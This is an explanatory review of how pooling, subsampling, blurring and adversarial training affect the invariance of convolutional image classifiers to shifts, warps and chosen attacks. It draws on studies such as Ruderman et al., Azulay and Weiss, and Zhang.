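# Pooling, occlusion and viewpoint: how invariant are image classifiers when someone tries to fool them?

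## What pooling, invariance and adversarial attack mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bicycle" or "otter". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which apply small learned detectors at every position in the image and build their answer from the responses. Pooling merges the responses from neighbouring positions into one number. Its designers wanted it to provide invariance, meaning that the answer stays the same when the object moves a little or changes shape slightly. In an adversarial attack, someone chooses a change to the image in order to cause an error, which makes it a harder test of invariance than ordinary photographs are.

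### From detectors to pooled responses

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small array of weights. The layer applies each filter at every position in the input, multiplying the filter's weights by the values under them and adding up the products. The weights stay the same across positions. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that sets negative values to zero. The resulting grid of values is the filter's feature map. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier ones as input, so a filter in the first layer may respond to an edge, while a filter many layers later may respond to a wheel or an eye.

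Here is an invented feature map for one detector, followed by the maps that result when the object moves one and then two columns to the right:

```
original      one column      two columns
0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
8 4 0 0       0 8 4 0         0 0 8 4
0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
4 0 0 0       0 4 0 0         0 0 4 0
```

Max pooling keeps the largest response in each neighbourhood and average pooling keeps the mean. With the four 2×2 blocks of the grid as neighbourhoods, they give the following (the slash separates the upper two blocks from the lower two):

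| | Original | One column | Two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 8 0 / 4 0 | 8 4 / 4 0 | 0 8 / 0 4 |
| Average pooling | 3 0 / 1 0 | 2 1 / 1 0 | 0 3 / 0 1 |
| Global max pooling | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Global average pooling | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shift of one column changes only one of the four max-pooled numbers, because the 8 stays inside its block. A shift of two columns changes all four. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) gives the general rule that local pooling weakens the effect of a shift only when the shift is much smaller than the neighbourhood. Global pooling treats the whole map as one neighbourhood, so its result does not change. Many networks use global average pooling just before the final classification.

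*Geometric deep learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2016) defines pooling as a function that combines the responses in a neighbourhood without regard to their order, such as the average or the maximum. Ignoring the order makes the result tolerant of movement, but it also discards information.

### Part models: pooling with a charge for displacement

The loss is easy to see with objects made of parts. A wheel detector and a handlebar detector, each pooled over the whole image, could give much the same two numbers for a bicycle and for a heap of bicycle parts. Deformable part models keep the arrangement of the parts but let it vary. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) describes a detector with one coarse "root" filter for the whole object and several finer filters for its parts. Each part has a preferred position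 relative to the root, called its anchor, and something like a spring holds it there.

Write $R_i(x,y)$ for the response of part detector $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The model pools these responses as

$$D_i(x,y)=\max_{dx,\,dy}\Big(R_i(x+dx,\;y+dy)-d_i\cdot(dx,\,dy,\,dx^2,\,dy^2)\Big).$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the anchor, $(dx,dy)$ is the displacement from it, and $d_i$ holds four learned numbers that set the spring's stiffness and rest position. With $d_i=(0,0,1,1)$ the penalty is the squared distance. The object's score at a given place is the root filter's response there, plus each part's $D_i$ at its anchor, plus a constant.

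With the squared-distance penalty, the second row of the original grid changes from 8 4 0 0 to 8 7 4 0. At the second column, the 8 is one step to the left, so its value after the penalty is 8 − 1 = 7, which is larger than the 4 already there. At the third column, the 8 is two steps away, so the pooled value is 8 − 4 = 4.

Max pooling is a special case of the same formula, as Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed. In one dimension, with a window that reaches $k$ positions to either side,

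$$M(p)=\max_{q}\big(R(q)-c(p-q)\big),\qquad c(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Max pooling does not penalize displacement inside its window and never selects a response outside it. With $k=1$ the example row becomes 8 8 4 0. A designer fixes the window in advance, whereas a part model searches the entire map and learns from data how far each part may move.

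A hidden part has no good response anywhere near its anchor, so displacing it doesn't help. The object's score loses that part's contribution but keeps the rest, which gives some protection against occlusion. Compositional convolutional networks (CompNets), a later family of models that score objects by their parts, can also mark positions as occluded.

### Where the hope came from

The idea that pooling would make recognition insensitive to position came from physiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, distinguished "simple" cells from "complex" ones. A complex cell typically responds equally strongly to a thin line anywhere within a range of positions (Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, 1978). Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a layered network on this model. Each of its "C-cells" collects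 signals from a group of "S-cells" that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and it responds strongly if at least one of them does. When the pattern moves a little, another S-cell responds and the C-cell stays active. (Fukushima used a weighted sum that levels off, where later networks often use a maximum.) In his simulations, the position of the pattern did not affect the last layer at all. Yann LeCun's early networks for handwriting kept the scheme, and his lecture slides label the convolutional layers "simple cells" and the pooling layers "complex cells", the latter "for invariance to small distortions". By 1998, such a network was reading several million bank cheques a day (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), which is good evidence that the design can handle ordinary handwriting but does not show how it handles distortions chosen by an opponent.

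### Invariance, equivariance and two ways to measure

Let $F$ be a network or part of one, $x$ an image and $T_v x$ the same image shifted by $v$. $F$ is invariant if $F(T_v x)=F(x)$, meaning that shifting the input doesn't change the output. It is equivariant if $F(T_v x)=T_v F(x)$, meaning that the output shifts with the input. Invariance is needed for classification and equivariance for locating an object. Bronstein and colleagues point out that signal processing traditionally uses "translation invariant" to mean equivariant in this sense.

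In the small grid, the feature map is equivariant and its global average is invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that the invariance follows from the equivariance, because if shifting the image only shifts the responses, their sum over all positions cannot change. The argument also covers parts that move by different amounts, as long as each detector's field of view stays within one part. But it fails for most modern networks because they use subsampling (also called stride), which keeps only every $s$-th position of a feature map.

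Pooling over positions doesn't cover rotation either. When a vertical edge is turned on its side, the detector for vertical edges stops responding and a different one starts, and pooling over positions can't combine their two maps. The analysis by Bruna and colleagues implies that a network has to pool along whichever coordinate the transformation changes, which for rotation would be orientation. Ordinary pooling helps with a slight turn only because the turn moves each small part of the object a short distance.

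Whether a trained network is invariant therefore has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on how the transformation is chosen. An average-case test applies a fixed or random one. One such measure is shift consistency, the percentage of images whose predicted class stays the same after a random shift. Azulay and Weiss stress that their one-pixel test is the same for every image and involves no search for a shift that fools the network. A worst-case test counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed transformation.

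Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose an object may sit at any of 81 positions, up to four pixels from the centre in each direction. A classifier that fails on every image at 4 of the 81 positions has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. A classifier that fails at all positions for 5% of the images and at none for the rest has the same average accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy is also 95%.

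### What the attacker may choose

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker by the set of changes they can make, written $\mathcal S$. Four such sets matter for pooling.

The most studied attacks make small changes to pixel values. The attacker may alter every pixel, but the size of the change $\delta$, measured by a norm, must stay under a limit $\varepsilon$. The usual norm is the largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), sets this limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. On the common scale of 256 brightness levels, 8/255 means at most eight levels up or down. Pooling offers no obvious defence against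 these attacks, because if an attacker raises all the responses in a neighbourhood by some amount, their maximum and average rise by the same amount.

An attacker who shifts and rotates an image has only three numbers to set, two offsets and an angle, and can search them more or less exhaustively. Even a small rotation of a finely patterned object may change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee about small pixel changes does not carry over to these attacks.

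With an adversarial patch, the attacker can change a limited region of the image without restriction, choosing the patch's content, its position, or both. A plain occluder is milder because it only hides part of the image. Pooling can make the classifier more vulnerable, because one extreme response is enough to shift the result. For example, changing a single 0 in the grid above to 160 raises the global average from 1 to 11.

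Lastly, the attacker may choose the camera's viewpoint on a three-dimensional object. Changing the viewpoint reveals some surfaces and hides others, so in general the new picture can't be made by rearranging the original. Felzenszwalb and colleagues acknowledged early on that a two-dimensional deformable model does not capture extreme changes of viewpoint well, so they used separate models, for instance one for bicycles seen from the side and another for bicycles seen from the front.

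Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or examples that fool another model. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box ones. Any attack may miss the most damaging change, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, is a lower bound.

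### Adversarial training and gradient penalties

Pooling builds tolerance into the architecture. The main rival approach leaves the architecture alone and uses gradients during training. Its standard form is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues state as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with true class $y$. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to $x$ that increases the loss most. The trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change, which is the outer minimum.

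Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a point near the image, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the limit if needed, and repeats. The trainer then updates the network on the attacked image instead of the original. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would hardly do better, but did not rule out rare changes that are much worse.

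Their 46% on CIFAR-10 has since been surpassed. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey by Bunzel, which covers leaderboard entries up to 2024, keeps 75.28% accuracy at the 8/255 limit under a standard battery of four attacks. Its accuracy on untouched images is 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the robust models lose an average of 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy compared with conventionally trained versions of their architectures. The method therefore improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy, and the robustness extends only to the set $\mathcal S$ used in training. To cover shifts or patches, one has to add them to that set.

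A cheaper relative penalises the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a method from 1992 called double backpropagation. Training minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The link to adversarial training comes from a straight-line approximation. For a small change, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$, and if $\delta$ may have length at most $\varepsilon$, the worst case adds $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. Keeping the gradient small thus limits the damage that an attacker can do in a single step. The analysis in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) likewise treats such a penalty as the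 regularisation that arises from one-step adversarial training.

The early evidence for gradient penalties was mixed. On small images of digits and letters, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that penalised networks resisted attacks transferred from other models, often better than adversarially trained networks when the changes were large. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and the adversarial training used only a one-step attack, which makes it a weak baseline. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives a more informative comparison on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 52% with the penalty and 56% with PGD-based adversarial training, and the penalty needed only 60% as much computation. The result depends on smooth activation functions, which may explain why the method had a poor reputation.

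An evaluation of a classifier that pools should establish three things: whether measurements show the invariance that pooling is supposed to give, whether an attacker who searches for a bad case can defeat that invariance, and how the classifier compares with adversarial training. The comparison with adversarial training means little unless both models faced the same attacker, and not every experiment includes such a test.

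## Random image deformations on networks with and without pooling

Early convolutional networks had a pooling layer after each convolutional stage, but later architectures dropped most of these layers and classified images as well or better. Either tolerance of distortion matters less than people thought, or networks can acquire it without pooling. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by warping images at random and measuring how much the responses changed inside networks with and without pooling, before and after training.

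The title is a little broader than the experiment, which only tests pooling layers interleaved between blocks of convolutional layers. All the networks, including those "without pooling", end in global average pooling. The measurements stop just before that last step, so they still show how the earlier layers behave without pooling.

### Warping the images and measuring the effect

Ruderman and colleagues warped ImageNet photographs, which were 224 pixels wide, by laying a 5×5 grid of control points over each one and moving every point at random by up to 10 pixels (about 4% of the width) in each direction. For CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, they used a 3×3 grid and moved the points by at most 2 pixels (about 6%). A smooth interpolation (a thin plate spline) then spread these movements over the pixels in between. Such warps can approximate small shifts, rotations and changes of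 pose, and a person would probably still give the warped picture the same label.

Write $r(x)$ for a layer's responses to image $x$, and $\tau(x)$ for the warped image. The measure of sensitivity is the normalised cosine distance,

$$\frac{d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(\tau(x))\big)}{\operatorname{median}\; d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(y)\big)}.$$

The cosine distance $d_{\cos}$ depends on the angle between two lists of responses, not on their overall strength. The denominator is the median distance between the responses to two different images from the dataset. A value of 0 means the warp had no effect on the layer, and a value of 1 means it changed the responses about as much as switching to an unrelated image would. The team averaged the result over 128 images. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

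The networks were variants of VGG, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions, with 13 convolutional layers for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10. After each block of layers, a downsampling step halves the height and width of the feature maps. On CIFAR-10 the team compared five versions of that step. The last column shows the result of each version on the upper left 2×2 block of the previous section's example grid, which has 0 0 in its top row and 8 4 below.

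| Downsampling | What replaces each 2×2 block | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsample | The top left value | 0 |
| Max-pool | The largest value | 8 |
| Average-pool | The mean | 3 |
| Strided | A weighted sum with learned weights | Depends on training |
| Strided-ReLU | The same, then normalised, with negative values set to zero | Depends on training |

To save computation, they compared only max-pool and strided-ReLU on ImageNet. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training images.

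### Before and after training

Before training, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to the warps than networks without it, as the designers of pooling expected. During training, the networks without pooling became more stable, while those with pooling became much more sensitive. By the end, the two kinds had nearly the same curves of sensitivity against depth on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the choice among the five downsampling steps made little difference.

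Ruderman and colleagues conclude that interleaved pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the stability of trained networks, which follows fairly directly from the curves. They also conclude that pooling makes a network too stable at the start, so that training has to undo some of it. Too much stability could hurt because, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, a handwritten one can be deformed into a seven, so a classifier that ignored every deformation could not tell them apart. But another possible explanation for the rise in sensitivity is that training makes networks more sensitive to small changes of almost any kind.

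A later study supports that second reading. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared the effect of a smooth random warp with the effect of random noise that alters the pixels by the same total amount:

$$R_f=\frac{\big\langle\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}.$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\eta$ is the noise, and the angle brackets denote a typical value over images and perturbations (the main results use medians). The warps typically moved pixels by about one pixel. Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1, so the networks responded about as strongly to a warp as to noise. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNet and EfficientNet, two newer families of convolutional networks.

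The ratio can fall even when sensitivity to warps rises, if sensitivity to noise rises faster. Petrini and colleagues found that more training data always made the networks more sensitive to noise, but made them more sensitive to warps in some cases and less in others. Ruderman and colleagues' measure has no noise baseline, so it can't distinguish a correction of pooling from this general trend.

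Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, which is about 2% at a ratio of 0.01 and about 10% at 0.25. The correlation between $R_f$ and test error was 0.97 on logarithmic scales, while sensitivity to warps alone predicted the error much less well. The architectures differ in many respects, so this correlation does not prove that a lower ratio causes better classification.

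In the same study, pooling was not enough for LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling. Its ratio reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested.

### Smooth filters as learned pooling

If the pooling layers don't determine the final stability, something in the learned weights must, and Ruderman and colleagues proposed that it is the smoothness of the filters. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights, so a convolutional layer can have much the same effect if the neighbouring weights in its filters are similar. If a single response of 8 moves from the first to the second position under a filter three positions wide, the filter's output stays at 8 with weights (1, 1, 1) but changes from 8 to −16 with weights (1, −2, 1).

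Their measure of smoothness is the normalised total variation of a layer's weights $W$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TV}(W)}{\|W\|_1},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(W)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\|W_{i,j}-W_{i+1,j}\|_1+\|W_{i,j}-W_{i,j+1}\|_1\Big).$$

$W_{i,j}$ contains the weights at position $(i,j)$ of all the layer's filters, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A lower score means smoother filters. A flat filter scores 0, a 3×3 edge detector with columns of 1, 0 and −1 scores 1, and a checkerboard of 1 and −1 scores about 2.7. The random filters of an untrained network average about 1.87.

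Three experiments link the smoothness of a network's filters to its stability under deformation. In the first, the more the random filters of untrained networks were blurred, the less sensitive the networks became to deformation. The second trained networks on artificial tasks in which every class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit, and stronger warps led to smoother filters. In the third, ordinary training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 made the filters smoother in every architecture.

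A control experiment trained the networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels that stayed fixed throughout training. Networks with different downsampling ended with very different patterns of sensitivity, and the smoothness of their filters also depended largely on the downsampling. Since the images were the same as before, the convergence seen with the original labels must depend on a real relation between images and labels.

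Filters also became smoother in the networks with pooling, yet those networks became more sensitive to warps, so smoothness alone can't explain the change in sensitivity.

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, separated the effect of smooth filters from that of channel pooling, their name for pooling across different detectors, such as detectors for the same edge at several angles. They removed channel pooling by randomly rewiring the connections between feature maps in successive layers while leaving each filter intact. The rewiring would have left the relative sensitivity $R$ unchanged at each layer if smooth filters fully explained its fall with depth, and would have stopped that fall if they explained none of it. The result lay in between, so trained networks use both mechanisms. In VGG networks trained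 on CIFAR-10, layers 2 to 6 developed smooth filters and layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, while on ImageNet every layer except the first did.

Tomasini and colleagues explain why stability to warps comes with sensitivity to noise. They trained networks on a toy task with two lit pixels on an empty background, where the class depends on the distance between the pixels. The networks learned nearly flat filters, which in effect turned their convolutional layers into pooling layers. Let $A$ be the width of the region over which a layer has pooled. Sensitivity to small displacements fell as $1/A^2$ in networks without stride and as $1/A$ in networks with stride, which were trained on a variant of the task. Sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to $A$ in both cases.

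Noise builds up in the pooled sum because the network first sets negative responses to zero. Random noise is negative as often as positive, so most of it would otherwise cancel, and the total over 100 positions would be only about 10 times the noise at one position. With the negative responses removed, nothing cancels and the total is about 100 times as large. This kind of pooling therefore amplifies noise even when nobody is attacking the network, but this result is for random noise, and we can infer little from it about noise that an attacker designs.

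### Scattering networks and why their proof needs fixed filters

The best theoretical case for pooling comes from scattering networks, which Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, constructed so that he could prove their stability. The difficulty he had to overcome is that a representation can be exactly invariant to shifts yet extremely sensitive to a slight stretch. For example, the strength of each spatial frequency in an image does not change when the image shifts. But stretching the image by 1% moves a pattern of frequency 10 to 9.9 and one of frequency 1,000 to 990, and this change grows without limit as the pattern gets finer.

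Mallat's solution uses wavelets, which are short, wave-like filters. Each responds to a band of frequencies, and the bands are wider for finer patterns, so after a 1% stretch a pattern still falls mostly within the same band. A scattering network applies wavelets at several scales and orientations, takes the magnitude of each response, and averages the magnitudes over a window of width $2^J$. This averaging is the pooling step. It discards fine detail, so the network applies wavelets again to the magnitudes before averaging, which recovers much of what would otherwise be lost. Bruna and Mallat, who obtained state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures with this design, give the guarantee as

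$$\|S(L_\tau x)-S(x)\|\;\le\; C\,m\,\|x\|\,\big(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\big),$$

leaving out a term that is negligible for regular warps. $S$ is the network's representation, $L_\tau x$ the warped image, $m$ the maximum number of wavelet steps and $C$ a constant. $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement of any point, and $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ measures the strongest local stretching. For a pure shift the second term is zero. A shift of 2 pixels with a 16-pixel window contributes 2/16 to the bracket, and doubling the window halves that. Wider pooling thus tightens the bound for shifts but does nothing for stretching, where stability depends on the wavelets.

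Ruderman and colleagues give two reasons why this proof does not settle the question for ordinary networks. The architectures differ in their connections, pooling and nonlinear functions. More importantly, the proof assumes fixed wavelets, whereas training changes an ordinary network's filters.

*Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) closed part of this gap by deriving a similar bound for networks with learned filters. This bound has an additional factor, $\prod_k\|W_k\|_2$, where $\|W_k\|_2$ is the most that layer $k$ can amplify its input. A scattering network never amplifies the difference between two images, but ordinary training puts no such limit on a layer. If each of 13 layers could double its input, the factor would be $2^{13}=8192$, and the bound would be too loose to be useful in practice.

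Bietti and Mairal also describe how stability can fail when a first-layer filter responds to a very fine repeating pattern. They add that a particular network may be more stable than the bound suggests if its filters are smooth enough, which agrees with Ruderman and colleagues' measurements. But Bietti and Mairal's proof assumes pooling at every layer, so it cannot explain why networks without interleaved pooling end up equally stable.

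### Random warps and chosen ones

The evidence on trained networks comes from convolutional architectures. VGG was already dated in 2018, and later tests extend the range to EfficientNet. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) still attributes the translation invariance of convolutional networks to pooling, but notes that transformers now dominate computer vision. Transformers are built differently, so the findings about filter smoothness may not carry over to them.

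A larger limitation for security is that Ruderman and colleagues drew their warps from one random distribution and averaged the results. They acknowledge this and suggest searching for the worst warp as future work, noting that earlier searches found networks quite sensitive to some geometric transformations. The scattering bound, by contrast, covers every warp of a given size, including one an attacker picks. A low average distance inside a network also doesn't guarantee a stable answer, since Azulay and Weiss found that tiny shifts can drastically change a network's prediction.

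The team also did not compare pooling with adversarial training, though the two are indirectly linked through the filters. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network look smoother than those of a normally trained one. The evidence is a visual comparison, and the difference is hard to see in 3×3 filters, though it was clearer in another architecture with 5×5 filters. This does not mean that smooth filters make a network safe. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) cites a finding that the leading defences of the time were nearly as vulnerable as undefended models when the attacker used smooth, low-frequency changes to the image.

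## One-pixel shifts and the attempts to repair pooling

Shifting a whole image by one pixel is about the mildest warp possible, so pooling should handle it better than any other. Ruderman and colleagues measured how warps change the responses inside a network. Azulay and Weiss asked the more practical question of how often a one-pixel change alters the network's answer. In the worst cases, the answer changed for nearly 30% of images.

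### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks of four designs (VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121) on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They gave each network pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel shift or a one-pixel change in size, and made the pairs in four ways. In the first, they cropped a random square from the photograph, resized it to the 224 pixels that most of the networks expect, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it one pixel. The third was the same, except that a simple algorithm filled the background with colours from the photograph. In the fourth, the small photograph stayed in place but grew by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

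People can't see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. With the moving crop, the top prediction changed in 5% to 14% of cases for the networks with published figures. With the black background, it changed in 11% to 29% of cases, most often for one of the two ResNet50 networks. The probability that network gave its top class also moved by 9 percentage points on average, so the changes can't all come from near-ties between two classes.

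An obvious objection to the higher figures is that they come from small photographs on black backgrounds, which are unlike anything in the training set. Azulay and Weiss respond by distinguishing full invariance, where a system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partial invariance, where it does so only for patterns like those in its training set. The result rules out full invariance, which the convolutional architecture was supposed to provide.

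### Subsampling and the sampling theorem

A network that ends in global average pooling would be fully invariant if it never subsampled, because a shift of the image would leave the sum of each detector's responses unchanged. (This assumes that no response falls off the edge of the map.) Azulay and Weiss also prove that subsampling does no harm under one condition. Let $r(x)$ be a detector's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. They call the detector "shiftable" if interpolation from the kept responses recovers all the others:

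$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i),$$

where $B$ is a fixed weighting curve. Summing over all positions and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i).$$

$K$ is the total weight of the curve, which is the same wherever the curve is centred. The left side is the sum over all positions, which doesn't change when the image shifts, so the sum over the kept positions can't change either. Subsampling is therefore harmless as long as the detector is shiftable.

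According to the sampling theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the response for the samples to represent it accurately. If the response varies faster, the samples misrepresent it, an error called aliasing. For example, sampling the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 at every second position gives all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts.

Suppose a part detector responds with 1 when the part is exactly at its centre and with 0 otherwise. If a stride of two keeps only the even pixels, the kept responses sum to 1 when the part lies on an even pixel and 0 when it lies on an odd one. A broader detector that responds with 1, 2, 1 around the part gives a sum of 2 in both cases, because the stride keeps the 2 when the part is on an even pixel and both 1s when it is on an odd one.

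The strides of a network's layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2 their product is 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600. To find where invariance is lost, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer in fewer than 5% of cases, and the rate rose with depth.

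Adding global average pooling to a network that still subsamples should then help only partly, and a recent experiment fits that. VGG-16 originally ends in dense layers, which give every position its own weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers with global average pooling and a single dense layer, then tested the network on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Mean accuracy over all the shifts rose from 64% to 66.4%, and the average drop relative to the centred image shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. Another variant, which also pools globally after each earlier block, cut the drop to 0.05 with an accuracy of 63.6%. The 66.4% and the 0.05 appear together in the abstract, but they belong to different networks. The first variant has 82,080 trainable parameters, compared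 with 5.2 million in the baseline.

The remaining sensitivity was periodic. On handwritten digits, with pooling sizes of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call the dense layers the primary source of the sensitivity. That may be true of large shifts in VGG, but it doesn't explain the one-pixel results. In Azulay and Weiss's test with the black background, the prediction changed in 29% of cases for a ResNet50 that already had global average pooling, but in only 11% for the VGG16 from the same software package.

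### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Average pooling does this to some extent, but max pooling, which gave better accuracy, largely replaced it. For years researchers treated the two as alternatives. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, combined them by splitting max pooling into two steps.

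Max pooling over pairs with a stride of two turns the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] into [0, 1, 0, 1]. If the signal shifts by one position, the output becomes [1, 1, 1, 1]. The pooling can be split into two steps. The first takes the maximum over pairs at every position, which gives [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1] for the original signal if it wraps around at the end. Shifting the input only shifts this result. The second step keeps every second value, and this causes the change in output because the even positions, counting from zero, hold [0, 1, 0, 1] and the odd ones hold [1, 1, 1, 1].

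Zhang inserts a blur between the two steps. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the dense maximum becomes [0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75]. Its even positions hold [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and its odd positions [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75]. These still differ, but both sum to 3, whereas without the blur the sums were 2 and 4. Global average pooling would now give the same result for both. The same method works for a convolution with stride. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the nonlinear function, blurs the result and then subsamples it.

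On ImageNet, a blur five positions wide raised the shift consistency of ResNet50 from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, and it improved in all nine networks that Zhang tried, which is surprising because blurring discards detail. The gains in consistency were larger on CIFAR-10. A VGG network trained without shifted images went from 88.1% to 98.1% with the widest blur, which added 12% to computing time. The blurred networks also learned smoother filters, by Ruderman and colleagues' measure. Ordinary training doesn't reward invariance for its own sake, and when Zhang let it adjust the blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-wide filter.

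He also ran a worst-case test on CIFAR-10, in which an adversary picks the shift. A network with the widest blur, trained without shifted images, did better than an unblurred network trained on randomly shifted ones. Neither he nor the teams who followed him with other repairs to subsampling tried a baseline with adversarial training, which would look for the worst shift of each image.

Max pooling can sometimes reduce a network's sensitivity to small shifts. The filters in the first layer often look like small patches of stripes, and their response swings between positive and negative as an image moves under them. Taking the maximum over neighbouring positions can catch the top of the swing wherever it falls. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* that the first max pooling layer can reduce aliasing in this way, but only for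 filters with certain frequencies and orientations.

### How a nonlinearity undoes the blur

Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred ImageNet networks with their own protocols and found only a modest improvement. When the photographs were much smaller than those in training, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. Their explanation is that blurring guarantees equal sums only in a linear system. They illustrate it with a single spike at two neighbouring positions and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1:

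| | Spike | After the blur | Every second value | Subtract 5, set negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Second position | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 1 |

(Their version of the last step keeps the value 6 instead of 1, but the sums still differ.) The blur works until the last step, since both sums are 8. But one version has its 8 spread over two moderate values and the other has most of it in a single high value, so applying a threshold gives different results. Whether this happens in a network depends on its learned weights and thresholds, so the architecture alone can't guarantee that it won't.

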